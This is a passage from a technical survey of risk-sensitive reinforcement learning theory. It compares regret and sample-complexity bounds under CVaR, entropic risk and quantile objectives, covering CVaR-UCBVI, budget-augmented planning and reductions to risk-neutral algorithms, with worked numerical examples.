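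Wang and colleagues extend the bandit bound to decision processes by placing the bandit at the end of a tree. Each action leads deterministically to a different successor state, and after H − 1 steps the learner reaches one of A^{H−1} leaves. Only the last action pays a reward. With A = 4 and H = 6, the tree has 1,365 states, and the learner chooses among 4,096 combinations of leaf and last action. Each episode tests one combination and provides no information about the rest. The process is therefore a bandit with about SA actions, and the regret is at least of order √(SAK/τ). The horizon does not appear in the bound because returns lie between 0 and 1. For identification, the same number of actions gives a lower bound of order SA/(τε²) episodes.

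The learner collects no reward before the last step, so its budget stays fixed until then, and the bound doesn't reflect any added difficulty from tracking a changing budget. For decision processes, Wang and colleagues' algorithm achieves the same rate only when returns have a continuous distribution, which excludes these examples because their rewards take only two values.

### Why very rare events decide the entropic value

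Under entropic risk the hardest events can be far rarer. Suppose that β is negative and that a run returns 0 with probability q and H otherwise. Write w = exp(−|β|H). Then

E[exp(βX)] = q + (1 − q)w,

and the entropic value is −1/|β| times the logarithm of this sum. Failures contribute q and successes about w, so failures matter as soon as q is comparable to w. For β = −1 and H = 10, w is about 1 in 22,000. Failures with this probability lower the value from 10 to 9.31, a loss of (log 2)/|β|, although they lower the mean by less than 0.0005. A learner that has played 10,000 episodes has probably not seen a single failure.

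The case of positive β is symmetric. A run that returns H with small probability w, and 0 otherwise, has an entropic value of about (log 2)/β.

The divergence again identifies the hardest failure probability. Telling apart two values that differ by a small ε takes

2q(1 − q)(1 − w)² / ( β²ε² (q + (1 − q)w)² )

observations per unit of divergence. This is largest at q = w/(1 + w), where it equals

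(e^{|β|H} − 1)² / ( 2β²ε² e^{|β|H} ).

Failures rarer than in the hardest case have too little effect on the value, and more common ones show up sooner in the data. For large |β|H, the expression is close to e^{|β|H}/(2β²ε²). With β = −1, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is about 1.1 million episodes, in which the learner can expect 50 failures in one problem and 60 in the other. As β goes to 0, the hardest failure probability tends to 1/2 and the expression tends to H²/(2ε²), the figure for the mean. This is 5,000 episodes for the same H and ε.

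### Regret under entropic risk

The first regret lower bound for this criterion came from Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. The learner chooses between two actions in the start state. Each leads either to a state that pays 1 at every later step or to a state that pays nothing, and neither state has an exit. For positive β, the worse action reaches the paying state with probability e^{−βH}. For negative β, it misses the paying state with probability e^{−|β|H}. The theorem gives, for large K and H, a regret of at least order

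((e^{|β|H/2} − 1)/|β|) √(T log T), with T = KH.

The exponent contains H/2 because two effects partly cancel. For positive β, a difference Δ in success probability changes the value by about Δe^{βH}/β. When the success probability is near e^{−βH}, a learner cannot detect a difference smaller than about e^{−βH/2}/√K from K episodes. Substituting this difference for Δ gives a loss of about e^{βH/2}/(β√K) per episode.

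Fei and colleagues stress that the exponential factor does not come from the scale of the entropic value. The entropic value of a return between 0 and H also lies between 0 and H, so the regret never exceeds KH, even for a learner that ignores its data. The lower bound is consistent with this limit because it applies only when K is at least of order e^{|β|H}. At K = e^{|β|H}, it amounts to a loss of about 1/|β| per episode, the same size as the effect of the undetected failures above. If a learner's regret grows like √K, however, it must include an exponential factor.

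Liang and Luo (2022), in *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds*, found an error in the last step of Fei and colleagues' proof. The argument yields √(K log K), but the last step replaces K with KH, which would require another factor of about √H. The corrected bound keeps the factor e^{|β|H/2} and has √(K log K) in place of √(T log T).

The remaining √(log K) is doubtful too. The proof relies on a result about how many times a learner must try the worse action. That result holds for a fixed pair of actions as K grows, but the proof lets the pair change with K. Some bandit algorithms achieve regret of order √K, without the logarithm, on every pair. The later lower bounds do not contain this factor.

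A problem with two actions also cannot show how regret depends on S and A. For positive β, Liang and Luo prove that, for large K,

E[Reg(K)] ≥ (1/(72√6)) ((e^{βH/6} − 1)/β) √(SAHK).

As β goes to 0, the bound reduces to √(H³SAK), the rate for the mean. The exponent has H/6 instead of H/2 because the construction can use up two thirds of the episode before any reward arrives. The paper does not resolve the case of negative β.

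### Episodes needed to identify a policy

Essakine and Vernade use nearly the same construction, which Domingues and colleagues designed for the mean, to bound the number of episodes for identification. An episode runs as follows:

1. The learner starts in a waiting state and may stay there for up to a fixed number of steps.
2. When it leaves, its actions take it down a tree of S − 3 states to a leaf, without randomness.
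3. At the leaf it takes one more action, which leads to a good state with some probability and to a bad state otherwise.
4. The good state pays rewards until the episode ends, and the bad state pays nothing.

The waiting state lets the learner choose when to arrive, and each episode tests one combination of departure time, leaf and last action. One combination has a slightly higher chance of reaching the good state than all the others. The number of combinations is of order SAH, where the factor of H comes from step-dependent transition probabilities, as in the benchmark for the mean.

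As in the two-action problem, the success probabilities are extreme, at about e^{−βH} for positive β and 1 − e^{−|β|H} for negative β. The proof compares each problem that has a special combination with a reference problem in which all combinations are equally good. In the first problem, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy that favours the special combination. In the reference problem, the returned policy can favour only a few combinations, so for most of them the learner must behave differently in the two problems. By an inequality of Kaufmann and colleagues, the expected number of visits to each such combination must then be at least about log(1/δ) divided by the divergence. Summing these visits gives a lower bound on the number of episodes.

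For small ε, the expected number of episodes is at least of order

(SAH/(β²ε²)) · ((e^{|β|G_max} − 1)²/e^{|β|G_max}) · log(1/δ).

The middle factor is the one from the two-outcome calculation above, with H replaced by G_max. Essakine and Vernade define G_max as the largest total reward that any policy can collect in one episode under the luckiest sequence of outcomes. It is at most H and can be far smaller. For example, if an episode lasts 100 steps and gives a single reward of 1 for reaching a goal, then G_max = 1. At |β| = 1 the middle factor is then 1.09, but it would be e^{100} with H in place of G_max. G_max does not depend on how likely the luckiest outcome is, so one large but improbable reward is enough to make it large.

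In the hard problems, G_max is the number of steps left for collecting rewards after waiting and walking down the tree. Liang and Luo's construction leaves at least a third of the episode, and with G_max = H/3 the factor e^{βG_max/2} becomes e^{βH/6}. In the two-action problem nearly every step can give a reward, so the factor is e^{βH/2}. The exponents differ only because G_max differs. A longer waiting phase adds combinations but leaves less time for rewards, so a single problem of this kind cannot have both a factor proportional to H in front and the full |β|H in the exponent.

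A waiting state would also add a factor of √H to the CVaR regret bound if transition probabilities changed from step to step. Wang and colleagues assume that these probabilities stay the same.

### Matching the exponents for regret and samples

The factors e^{|β|H/2} in regret and e^{|β|H} in sample size are the same statement in different units. A regret of C√K converts into C²/ε² episodes, and with C = e^{|β|H/2}√(SAH)/|β| this gives

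K = SAH e^{|β|H} / (β²ε²).

Essakine and Vernade make the reverse calculation to obtain a regret lower bound. They fix K and let ε be the largest gap at which the learner still cannot find the special combination. For large |β|G_max, this gap is of order e^{|β|G_max/2}√(SAH/K)/|β|. Losing it in most of the K episodes gives

E[Reg(K)] ≥ c · (e^{|β|G_max/2}/|β|) √(SAHK)

for some constant c. With β = −1 and G_max = 10, the exponential factor is 148 in the regret and about 22,000 in the number of episodes. An algorithm whose regret grows like e^{|β|H} is therefore far from optimal, even though its exponent looks like the one in the sample complexity bound.

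### With a simulator

The exponential remains when the learner has a simulator. For recursive entropic risk in discounted processes, Mortensen and Talebi prove that a learner needs at least

SA e^{|β|/(1−γ)} / (β²ε²)

calls, up to constants and logarithms. The bound holds for value learning and policy learning, and for both signs of β. The effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of G_max because it is the largest possible discounted return.

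Their hard problems have one state with reward 1 at every step and another with reward 0 at every step. Every other state-action pair has reward 0 and leads to the reward-1 state with probability p or p + Δ. Only one transition is random, so the entropic value has a simple formula. Samples from one pair carry no information about another, so the learner has to call the simulator separately for each of about SA pairs. For policy learning, they add an action with a known effect, like the safe action in the first example. Since the randomness ends after one step, the same calculation works for static entropic risk. The return is then γ/(1 − γ) or 0, and the exponent becomes |β|γ/(1 − γ).

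The precise theorem has e^{|β|/(1−γ)} − 3 instead of the exponential alone, so it gives no information when |β| is at most (1 − γ) log 3, or about 0.011 for γ = 0.99. This is partly because of a simplification that Mortensen and Talebi make in the last step. Even without it, their bound goes to 0 as β goes to 0, because their choice of p tends to 0 or 1, which makes the transitions easy to estimate. Using the failure probability w/(1 + w) from above, with w = e^{−|β|/(1−γ)}, would avoid this and give a limit of SA/((1 − γ)²ε²), still a factor of 1/(1 − γ) below the benchmark for the mean. Azar and colleagues obtained the missing factor with a richer construction, but Mortensen and Talebi report that the optimal entropic value in that construction has no explicit formula.

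### Polynomial and exponential prices

The table uses the two-outcome calculations to compare the risk measures. For each measure, it gives the number of observations needed for the hardest pair of problems, as a multiple of the number needed for the mean at the same accuracy.

| Criterion | Hardest failure probability (β < 0 for entropic risk) | Observations relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 1 |
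| CVaR, τ = 0.25 | 0.25 | 12 |
| CVaR, τ = 0.05 | 0.05 | 76 |
| CVaR, τ = 0.01 | 0.01 | 396 |
| Entropic, \|β\|H = 1 | 0.27 | 1.09 |
| Entropic, \|β\|H = 5 | 0.0067 | 5.9 |
| Entropic, \|β\|H = 10 | 0.000045 | 220 |
| Entropic, \|β\|H = 20 | 0.000000002 | 1.2 million |

For CVaR the multiple is 4(1 − τ)/τ when τ is at most 1/2, and it does not depend on episode length. For entropic risk it depends on |β|H. At β = −0.5, if every step can give a reward of 1, it is 5.9 for episodes of 10 steps, 220 for 20 steps and 1.2 million for 40 steps. Entropic risk needs less data when episodes are short or risk aversion is mild, and CVaR needs much less when episodes are long. Lowering |β| as episodes get longer would keep |β|H constant, but the criterion would then penalise a loss of a given size less.

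Essakine and Vernade regard the exponential factor as intrinsic to entropic risk, not as evidence that the criterion is unsuitable for learning. They point out that guarantees for CVaR rely on assumptions about the distribution of returns. This is true of the sharpest rate, √(SAK/τ), but Wang and colleagues also prove a regret bound of order √(SAK)/τ without such assumptions, and it is still polynomial in 1/τ. Entropic risk has a clearer advantage in computation, because planning for it does not require a budget.

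## Regret guarantees for static CVaR

A two-step episode with τ = 0.6 shows why planning for static CVaR requires a budget. The first step gives a reward of 0 or 0.5 with equal probability, whatever the learner does. Both outcomes lead to the same state, where the learner chooses between a certain reward of 0.25 and a gamble that gives 0.5 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise.

| Policy | Returns (probabilities) | CVaR |
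|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0.25 (0.5), 0.75 (0.5) | 0.333 |
| Always gamble | 0 (0.1), 0.5 (0.5), 1 (0.4) | 0.417 |
| Gamble only after a 0 | 0 (0.1), 0.5 (0.4), 0.75 (0.5) | 0.458 |
| Gamble only after a 0.5 | 0.25 (0.5), 0.5 (0.1), 1 (0.4) | 0.292 |

A Markov policy cannot react to the first reward, so it gambles with the same probability p in both cases. Its CVaR is (0.2 + 0.05p)/0.6, which reaches its maximum of 0.417 at p = 1. The best policy gambles after a 0 and plays safe after a 0.5. Every return that follows a 0 is among the worst 60% of outcomes, so the gamble's higher mean there, 0.4 against 0.25, raises CVaR. After a 0.5, a win would raise the return from 0.75 to 1, but most of that gain would fall outside the worst 60%, while a loss would lower the return to 0.5, which is within the worst 60%.

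The loss from ignoring past rewards can be larger. *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* contains a similar two-step example with τ = 0.25, where the best policy has a CVaR of 0.75 and Markov policies reach at most 0.5.

### Adding the budget to the state

A policy that may depend on the whole history is expensive to search for, since the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, showed in 2011 that one extra number is enough. They start from the formula for CVaR as a maximum over b and change the order of the two maximisations:

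max over π of CVaR_τ(R(π)) = max over b of { b − (1/τ) · min over π of E[(b − R(π))⁺] }.

For a fixed b, the inner problem is to minimise the expected shortfall below b. This is an ordinary expectation, and the only thing the learner needs to know about the past is how much of b the rewards so far have left uncovered. That remainder is the budget. It starts at b and becomes b′ = b − r after a reward r. Write V_h(s, b) for the lowest expected shortfall that a learner can achieve from step h onwards in state s with budget b. It satisfies

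V_{H+1}(s, b) = b⁺,

V_h(s, b) = min over a of E[ V_{h+1}(s′, b − r) ].

This is the ordinary Bellman recursion on pairs (s, b), with costs only at the end. Bäuerle and Ott prove that the best policy that depends only on the state and the budget does as well as any policy that uses the full history. They work with discounted costs, where the budget becomes (b − r)/γ after each step. The last task is to choose the starting budget b that maximises b − V_1(s₁, b)/τ, where s₁ is the start state.

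In the example, a learner at the second step with budget b′ compares the safe action's shortfall, (b′ − 0.25)⁺, with the gamble's, 0.8(b′ − 0.5)⁺ + 0.2(b′)⁺. The safe action is better for budgets between 0 and 0.3125, and the gamble is better above that. The table gives the result for four starting budgets.

| Starting b | After a 0 | After a 0.5 | V_1 | b − V_1/τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | safe | either | 0 | 0.25 |
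| 0.5 | gamble | either | 0.05 | 0.417 |
| 0.75 | gamble | safe | 0.175 | 0.458 |
| 1 | gamble | gamble | 0.35 | 0.417 |

The best starting budget is 0.75. After a reward of 0.5, the remaining budget is 0.25, which the safe action covers exactly. After a reward of 0, the budget is still 0.75, which neither action can cover. The gamble then leaves an expected shortfall of 0.35, compared with 0.5 for the safe action.

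The budget also gives static CVaR a time-consistent interpretation. Bäuerle and Ott point out that an agent who fixes the threshold b at the start and later minimises the expected shortfall below what remains of it never has a reason to change the plan.

### Learning the transitions: CVaR-UCBVI

The recursion needs the transition probabilities, which a learner has to estimate. Wang and colleagues adapt UCBVI, a standard algorithm for the mean return, whose name stands for upper confidence bound value iteration. Their version, CVaR-UCBVI, assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that the learner knows the distribution of the reward for each state and action. Before episode k, it goes through three steps of calculation, and then it plays:

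1. Estimate the transitions. Let N(s, a) be the number of times the learner has taken action a in state s, and let P̂(s′ | s, a) be the fraction of those times in which s′ came next.
2. Plan backwards with lowered shortfalls. Start from V̂_{H+1}(s, b) = b⁺. For each earlier step, state, budget and action, compute Û_h(s, b, a) = Σ_{s′} P̂(s′ | s, a) E_r[V̂_{h+1}(s′, b − r)] − bonus. The planned action has the lowest Û_h, and V̂_h(s, b) is that lowest value, or 0 if it is negative.
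3. Choose the starting budget b̂ that maximises b − V̂_1(s₁, b)/τ over b between 0 and 1.
4. Play one episode from budget b̂, taking the planned action for the current state and budget and subtracting each reward from the budget.

The simplest bonus is √(L/N(s, a)) with L = log(HSAK/δ). It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average of N observations that lie between 0 and 1. A shortfall is a loss, so lowering its estimate makes a rarely tried action look better than its observed results, and the learner tries it. The function of b in step 3 is not concave (in the example above, with exact values, its slope rises from 1/6 to 5/6 at b = 0.3125), so the search must cover the whole range of b. Rounding rewards to a grid makes steps 2 and 3 feasible on a computer.

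The proof needs the lowered estimates to lie below the true optimal shortfalls for all budgets at once, because b̂ depends on the data. With high probability they do. Write V̂_k(b) for the estimate at the start state, and V_k(b) for the true expected shortfall of the policy played in episode k. Then

CVaR* ≤ b̂ − V̂_k(b̂)/τ and CVaR(R(π_k)) ≥ b̂ − V_k(b̂)/τ.

The left inequality holds because the estimates are too low and b̂ is the best budget for them. The right one holds because the CVaR of a policy is a maximum over budgets, of which b̂ is one. Subtracting gives

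CVaR* − CVaR(R(π_k)) ≤ W_k/τ, with W_k = V_k(b̂) − V̂_k(b̂).

The regret is therefore at most 1/τ times the sum of the estimation gaps W_k. Each gap is at most a constant times the expected sum of the bonuses along the policy's trajectory, plus a smaller correction. Since the learner plays that same policy, a large gap means that it is about to visit pairs with few observations, and each visit shrinks their bonus. Over K episodes, the HK visits are shared among SA pairs. A pair with n visits contributes 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n, which is at most 2√n. The sum of these bounds is largest when the visits are spread evenly, which gives a total of at most 2√(SAHK). With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a million episodes, an even spread gives each pair 250,000 visits and a contribution of at most 1,000, for a total of at most 40,000.

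### Why the budget needs no exploration

Adding the budget turns S states into infinitely many pairs (s, b). A learner that treated these pairs as unrelated states would need observations of each one. Even if the budget were restricted to a grid of 100 values, the factor √S in the regret would become √(100S), which is ten times as large.

CVaR-UCBVI avoids this problem because the next state depends on s and a but not on b. Suppose that in the example winning and losing lead to different next states, and that the learner won 14 of its first 20 gambles. With the estimated win probability of 0.7, the gamble's expected shortfall is 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 at budget 0.25 and 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.4 at budget 0.75. All 20 observations count for both budgets, whatever budgets the learner held at the time. The budget follows the known rule b′ = b − r, so the learner does not have to estimate how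 it changes. The Hoeffding bonus therefore depends only on s and a.

If the learner does not know the reward distributions, it must estimate them too, but an observed reward is again informative for every budget. The problem is harder when the learner never observes a numerical reward. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies a learner that sees one comparison per episode between its run and a fixed reference run, and an adversary may flip up to C of these comparisons. With known transitions and a reward that is linear in d features, the regret bound is of order d√(K/τ) + dC/τ, up to logarithms and a constant that depends on how informative the comparisons are.

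### Four rates

*Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gave the first regret bound for static CVaR. Its optimistic algorithm adds an imaginary state that pays the maximum reward forever, lowers each estimated transition probability by its possible error, and moves the removed probability to the imaginary state. It also shifts the estimated reward distributions upwards. The bound covers every objective that is a weighted average of quantiles and is proportional to the largest weight, which is 1/τ for CVaR. Dividing the bound by H to normalise the returns gives a leading term of √(S³AHK)/τ.

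Bastani and colleagues expected that a finer analysis could remove the extra factor of S. They attribute one √S to the algorithm lowering all transition probabilities by the same amount, and the other to estimating the reward distributions. CVaR-UCBVI with the Hoeffding bonus removes both and has regret of order √(SAHK)/τ. However, it assumes the reward distributions are known, so the two results are not directly comparable.

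Replacing the Hoeffding bonus with a Bernstein bonus removes the next factor, √H. The Hoeffding bonus allows the next-state shortfall to vary from 0 to 1 at every step, although the shortfall of a whole episode also lies between 0 and 1. The Bernstein bonus is of order √(σ²/N), where σ² is the estimated variance of the next-state shortfalls at the current budget. Because σ² is an estimate, CVaR-UCBVI also keeps a second set of shortfall estimates, raised by the bonus, and enlarges the bonus by the distance between the two sets.

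The gain comes from the same argument about accumulated variance as in the benchmark for the mean. The one-step variances along an episode add up, on average, to the variance of the final shortfall (b̂ − R(π_k))⁺. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of all the terms √(σ²/N) is at most

√(sum of all σ²) × √(sum of all 1/N).

The first sum is about K times the variance of one episode's shortfall, and the second is of order SA up to a logarithmic factor. The variance is at most 1, so the regret is of order √(SAK)/τ for any distribution of returns.

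The bound of 1 is loose. If b̂ were the τ-quantile of the return, the variance would be at most τ, which would reduce the first sum to τK and the regret to √(SA · τK)/τ = √(SAK/τ), matching the lower bound. Wang and colleagues prove this rate under the assumption that the return of every policy has a density of at least p_min. This assumption makes the CVaR objective strongly curved in b, so any budget with a nearly optimal value must lie near the quantile. The variance is then at most 2τ + 4W_k/p_min, and the W_k term affects only lower-order parts of the regret bound.

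The table gives the values of the four leading terms, without constants or logarithms, for S = 10, A = 4, H = 10, τ = 0.05 and a million episodes.

| Guarantee | Leading term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | √(S³AHK)/τ | 4,000,000 |
| CVaR-UCBVI, Hoeffding bonus | √(SAHK)/τ | 400,000 |
| CVaR-UCBVI, Bernstein bonus, any returns | √(SAK)/τ | 126,000 |
| CVaR-UCBVI, Bernstein bonus, density at least p_min | √(SAK/τ) | 28,000 |

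No learner can lose more than 1 per episode, so a bound above 1,000,000 carries no information here.

### The density assumption

The assumption behind the last row fails throughout the setting that most of the theory uses, where rewards are fixed numbers and there are finitely many states, actions and steps. A deterministic policy then has only finitely many possible returns, so its return has no density.

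Wang and colleagues need this condition because no estimator can reliably estimate a quantile without some such condition. Suppose a return is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its 0.5-quantile, conventionally the smallest b with P(X ≤ b) ≥ 0.5, is 0. The median of an odd number of samples is equally likely to be 0 or 1, however many samples there are. They also prove that no other estimator avoids this problem. If the probability of a 0 were 0.499 instead of 0.5, the quantile would be 1, and telling the two cases apart takes a very large number of samples.

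CVaR barely changes between the two cases. At τ = 0.5 it is 0 in the first and 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 in the second. In the first case, b − (1/τ)E[(b − X)⁺] equals b − 2 × 0.5b = 0 for every b between 0 and 1, so every budget in that range is equally good and the learner doesn't need to know which one is the quantile. Wang and colleagues use this to obtain the rate √(AK/τ) for all reward distributions in problems with a single state and a single step. Their proof compares the CVaR of the observed rewards with the true CVaR. In a decision process, the lowered estimate V̂ is not the CVaR of any observed sample, and they left open whether the assumption could be dropped there.

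Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, shows that it can, for the same algorithm with the same Bernstein bonus. The argument is short. A learner with budget 0 can never fall short, because rewards are nonnegative, so the optimal shortfall from budget 0 is 0. The estimate V̂_k(0) lies below the optimal shortfall and is never negative, so it is 0 too. Budget 0 is one of the options in step 3 and has the value 0 − 0/τ = 0. The chosen budget must be at least as good:

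b̂ − V̂_k(b̂)/τ ≥ 0, and hence V̂_k(b̂) ≤ τb̂ ≤ τ.

The true expected shortfall of the policy is larger than the estimate by W_k, so it is at most τ + W_k. Now let Y be the shortfall of the episode. It lies between 0 and 1, so Y² ≤ Y, and

Var(Y) ≤ E[Y²] ≤ E[Y] ≤ τ + W_k.

This bound previously required a density and had a worse coefficient for W_k. In the two-step example, the policy's shortfall is 0.75 with probability 0.1, 0.25 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 0.175, below τb = 0.45, and its variance is 0.051, below the mean.

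The proof works because it controls only the average shortfall, not the probability that the return is at most b̂. That probability can be far above τ if many episodes return exactly b̂, but those episodes have zero shortfall. So Essakine and Vernade's remark that CVaR guarantees depend on assumptions about the return distribution no longer applies to the best rate.

### How many episodes the rate requires

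Summing the variance bound over episodes gives at most τK plus the sum of the gaps W_k, and the gaps add up to order √(SAHK) by the counting argument for the Hoeffding bonus. The first part produces the rate √(SAK/τ). The second part, together with errors in the estimated variances, leaves terms that grow more slowly in K but have the full factor 1/τ. With probability at least 1 − δ, and with L = log(HSAK/δ), Chen's theorem bounds the regret by

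25L√(SAK/τ) + (300/τ)SAHK^{1/4}L² + (400/τ)S²AHL³.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the leading term is the largest once K exceeds both S²A²H⁴/τ² and S³AH²/τ. In the table's example, these thresholds are 6.4 billion and 8 million episodes. At a million episodes, the leading term is 28,000 and the K^{1/4} term is about 250,000. With the stated constants and δ = 0.05, the whole bound falls below K, the loss of a learner that ignores its data, only after about 8 trillion episodes.

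The constants in such proofs are loose, so the algorithm may do much better than its guarantee. The lower-order terms also come almost unchanged from Wang and colleagues' analysis. The result still establishes how regret grows in the long run for a fixed τ but, as Chen notes, it doesn't cover the case where τ shrinks as K grows and the terms with 1/τ may remain dominant.

### Reducing the problem to risk-neutral learning

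The step from estimation gaps to regret does not depend on the form of the shortfall. *A Reductions Approach* uses this to turn any suitable algorithm for the mean return into one for any OCE. The reduction adds the same budget to the state and sets the reward to zero until the last step, where it becomes u(r − b). Here r is the original last reward, b is the budget before it, and u is the utility that defines the OCE. Maximising the mean return of this augmented process from the right starting budget maximises the OCE of the original process.

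The risk-neutral algorithm must meet two conditions. Its value estimates must be optimistic for every starting state, up to a small slack, and the sum over episodes of estimate minus achieved value must grow more slowly than K. Before each episode the learner chooses b̂ to maximise b plus the optimistic value of starting with b, then lets the algorithm play from there. The two inequalities from the CVaR proof, with u in place of the shortfall, show that the OCE regret is at most the risk-neutral regret times the largest size of u on the interval from −1 to 1. For returns between 0 and 1, this factor is

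- 1/τ for CVaR,
- 1 + c for the mean minus c times the variance,
- (e^{|β|} − 1)/|β| for risk-averse entropic risk.

With UCBVI as the risk-neutral algorithm and a Hoeffding bonus, the regret bound is the factor times √(SAHK), which for CVaR gives the second row of the table. For the mean–variance criterion with c = 1, risk sensitivity doubles the bound. For entropic risk, the reduction gives a loose bound. At β = −10 on this scale, the factor is about 2,200, whereas the corresponding factor in the lower bound is e⁵/10, or about 15. Algorithms built for entropic risk can use its multiplicative structure instead of the reduction.

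The reduction also recovers the sharp CVaR rate if the regret of the risk-neutral algorithm shrinks with the variance of the returns. If this regret is at most √(C₁ × total variance) + C₂, where C₁ is about SA for a finite process, the reduction gives √(C₁K/τ) under a density assumption. Chen applies the budget-0 argument here too and proves a bound of 2√(C₁K/τ) + (C₁ + 2C₂)/τ without the density assumption, as long as the optimism is exact. The argument is specific to CVaR, and Chen does not claim a similar result for other utilities.

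The main attraction of the reduction is that it also applies to processes with very many states and a simple hidden structure. In that setting, including the budget can worsen the regret bound, depending on the algorithm. An algorithm that estimates transitions still doesn't need to learn how the budget changes. An algorithm that estimates values directly, without a model of the transitions, has to learn a function of both state and budget, and the paper's bound for one such method grows with the square root of the number of possible returns.

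### Regret for quantiles

Some applications set a target for a quantile, such as the delivery time that 95% of orders must meet. The quantile and the CVaR can rank policies in opposite orders. In an example from Bäuerle and Ott, one action costs 0 or 2 with equal probability and the other always costs 0.5. At level 0.5, the quantile of the cost is 0 for the first action and 0.5 for the second, but the CVaR, which averages over the worst half of outcomes, is 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

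With known transitions, planning for a quantile uses the same extra state. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (Xia and Pan, 2025) reduces the problem to minimising the probability that the total reward falls below a target, then searching over targets. The terminal value b⁺ is replaced by 1 if the total reward is below the target and 0 otherwise.

Learning is much harder, because a tiny change in a probability can move a quantile by a large amount, as in the example of a return that is 0 or 1. Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives*, prove a regret bound of order

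(2/κ)^{H+1} H √(SAHK)

up to logarithms, for rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. Here κ is the smallest probability that any single value of the remaining return can have, over all steps, states, actions and policies. The exponent arises because they propagate quantiles from step to step. If the quantiles at the next step are wrong by x, those at the current step can be wrong by 2x/κ, and after H steps the factor is (2/κ)^H. For κ = 0.1 and H = 10 it is about 10¹³. The bound also contains a "constant" that grows with S, by up to about √S, and the algorithm needs κ as an input.

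The recursion for CVaR avoids this growth because it propagates expected shortfalls. An error of x in the expected shortfall at the next step causes an error of at most x at the current step, and the factor 1/τ enters only once, at the start state.

Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives*, remove the exponential in H by applying the risk measure only once, to the distribution of the whole return. Their algorithm replaces the τ-quantile with the average of the quantiles at levels between τ − w and τ. With w = τ this average is exactly the CVaR, and as w goes to 0 it approaches the quantile. A small shift in the return distribution changes it by at most 1/w times the shift. The algorithm begins at w = τ and narrows the window in proportion to 1/log k, where k is the episode number. Its regret is of order

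(H²/τ)√(SAK) + H e^{τ/ρ},

again up to logarithms. The number ρ measures how close the τ-quantile is to jumping down to a lower value. For each policy, take τ minus the probability of a return strictly below the quantile, and let ρ be the smallest such difference. Once w is below ρ, the average equals the quantile for every policy. Until then, which takes about e^{τ/ρ} episodes, each episode can cost on the order of H.

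For τ = 0.5, the waiting time is about 22,000 episodes if ρ = 0.05, and about 5 × 10²¹ if ρ = 0.01. Long episodes tend to make ρ small, because ρ is at most the probability of the quantile value, and longer episodes usually spread the return over more values. For example, if an episode consists of ten fair coin flips and heads on flip h gives a reward of 2^{−h}, the return has 1,024 equally likely values. Then ρ is at most 1/1,024, and e^{τ/ρ} is at least e^{512}. The waiting time still depends on H through ρ, and in such cases the dependence is worse than before.

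They also prove a lower bound of order (H/ρ)√(AK) for large K, which shows that ρ matters for every learner. This is consistent with the upper bound, even though that bound's leading term does not contain ρ. The leading term includes a factor of (log K)/τ, which is at least 1/ρ when K exceeds e^{τ/ρ}. For smaller K, the second term of the upper bound is already larger than HK, the most that any learner can lose.

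Exact planning is a separate obstacle. Deciding whether the quantile of a fixed policy lies below a given number is PP-hard, and therefore at least as hard as any problem in NP, even with two states and one action. The regret bound assumes a planner that solves such problems exactly.

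## Identifying a policy under a static risk measure

A learner that only has to return one good policy can convert a regret guarantee, explore before it has a reward function and plan afterwards, or draw transitions from a simulator. Researchers have proved sample-size bounds for all three approaches under static CVaR, but the bounds use different sample units and return scales.

### Converting a regret guarantee

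A regret of C√K over K episodes means that about C²/ε² episodes are enough to find an ε-optimal policy. For CVaR-UCBVI with returns between 0 and 1, Wang and colleagues proved C² = SA/τ² for any return distribution, and Chen lowered it to SA/τ. The table gives the resulting episode counts for 20 states, 5 actions, τ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, without constants or logarithms.

| Criterion | Rate | Episodes |
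|---|---|---|
| Mean return | SA/ε² | 40,000 |
| CVaR, Chen's bound | SA/(τε²) | 800,000 |
| CVaR, earlier bound | SA/(τ²ε²) | 16 million |

The lower bound for identification matches the rate in the middle row. Repeated runs need about 8,000 more episodes to evaluate each candidate policy.

The 800,000 episodes come from the leading term of the regret bound alone. Both CVaR bounds also have two lower-order terms, SAHK^{1/4}/τ and S²AH/τ, which matter at this accuracy. For episodes of 10 steps, the average regret falls to 0.05 after about 47 million episodes under Chen's bound and 82 million under the earlier one. The sharper leading term therefore saves less than half of the episodes instead of 95%. This term determines the total only when ε is below about √(τ/(SA))/H², which is 0.0002 in the example.

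All of these counts grow with S, so they are not useful for processes with very many states. Zhao, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs*, replace S with the dimension d of a hidden structure. They assume that each transition probability is an inner product of two d-dimensional vectors, one depending on the current state and action and the other on the next state. The learner does not know the vectors but has a finite class F of models that contains the true one. It repeatedly fits a model by maximum likelihood, plans with an exploration bonus and collects new episodes that end in random actions. At the end it returns a policy and starting budget drawn uniformly from those it has played.

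With returns rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bound is

H⁵A²d⁴ log|F| / (τ²ε²) episodes.

The number of states no longer appears in the bound, but the other factors are large. With d = 5, A = 5 and H = 10, and ignoring log|F|, the bound is smaller than the one for unstructured processes only when there are more than about 31 million states. Zhao and colleagues expect the right dependence on τ to be 1/τ, as in the unstructured case. They state their guarantee with probability 1 − δ, but reaching that probability takes repeated runs, because a single uniform draw is not enough.

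### Exploring before the reward is known

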